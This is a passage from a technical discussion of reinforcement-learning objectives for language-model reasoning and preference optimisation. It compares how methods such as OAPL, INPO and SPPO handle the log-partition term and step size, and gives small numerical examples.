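Sakhi and colleagues propose using the mean reward and adding 1 nat to every target, which guarantees a cautious update. In their experiments, this was more stable than OAPL with older responses and less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. The method in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) instead reduces the noise by using samples from the starting model to estimate the log-partition term before training, so it needs only one response per problem during training.

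### What carries over to preference pairs

In INPO, as in REBEL, the log-partition term cancels, which avoids the estimation error that may have destabilised the exact target. But INPO also lacks the hidden χ² penalty, because with unlimited random pairs its minimiser is the exact exponential update, so the penalty can't explain why published INPO runs work with a step size of 200.

By contrast, SPPO replaces $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$. This is the mean-reward approximation with win rates as the rewards, because a policy's average win rate against itself is one half. The theorem of Xu and colleagues therefore applies directly, so SPPO performs mirror descent with an added χ² penalty when the win rates are accurate and the fit is complete.

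The gap between the exact update and SPPO's version depends on the preferences. In the earlier three-way cycle with $\eta = 20$ and no reference penalty, the exact update raises C's probability from 0.10 to 0.18, and SPPO's version raises it to 0.16. The gap is much larger when a rare response is clearly the best. Suppose a response with a probability of 1% beats all the others every time, and the others are evenly matched. Its win rate is 0.5 higher than theirs, so a step size of 20 has the same effect as a step size of 10 on 0/1 rewards. The exact update raises its probability to 99.6%, but SPPO's version raises it only to 26%.

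The finding that scores were similar across step sizes is harder to apply to preference optimisation. It comes from training with short rounds, a loss scaled to keep the gradient similar, and rewards that do not change with the policy. In a preference game, where rewards do change with the policy, a step size that is harmless in mathematics training could still make the policy swing between rounds.
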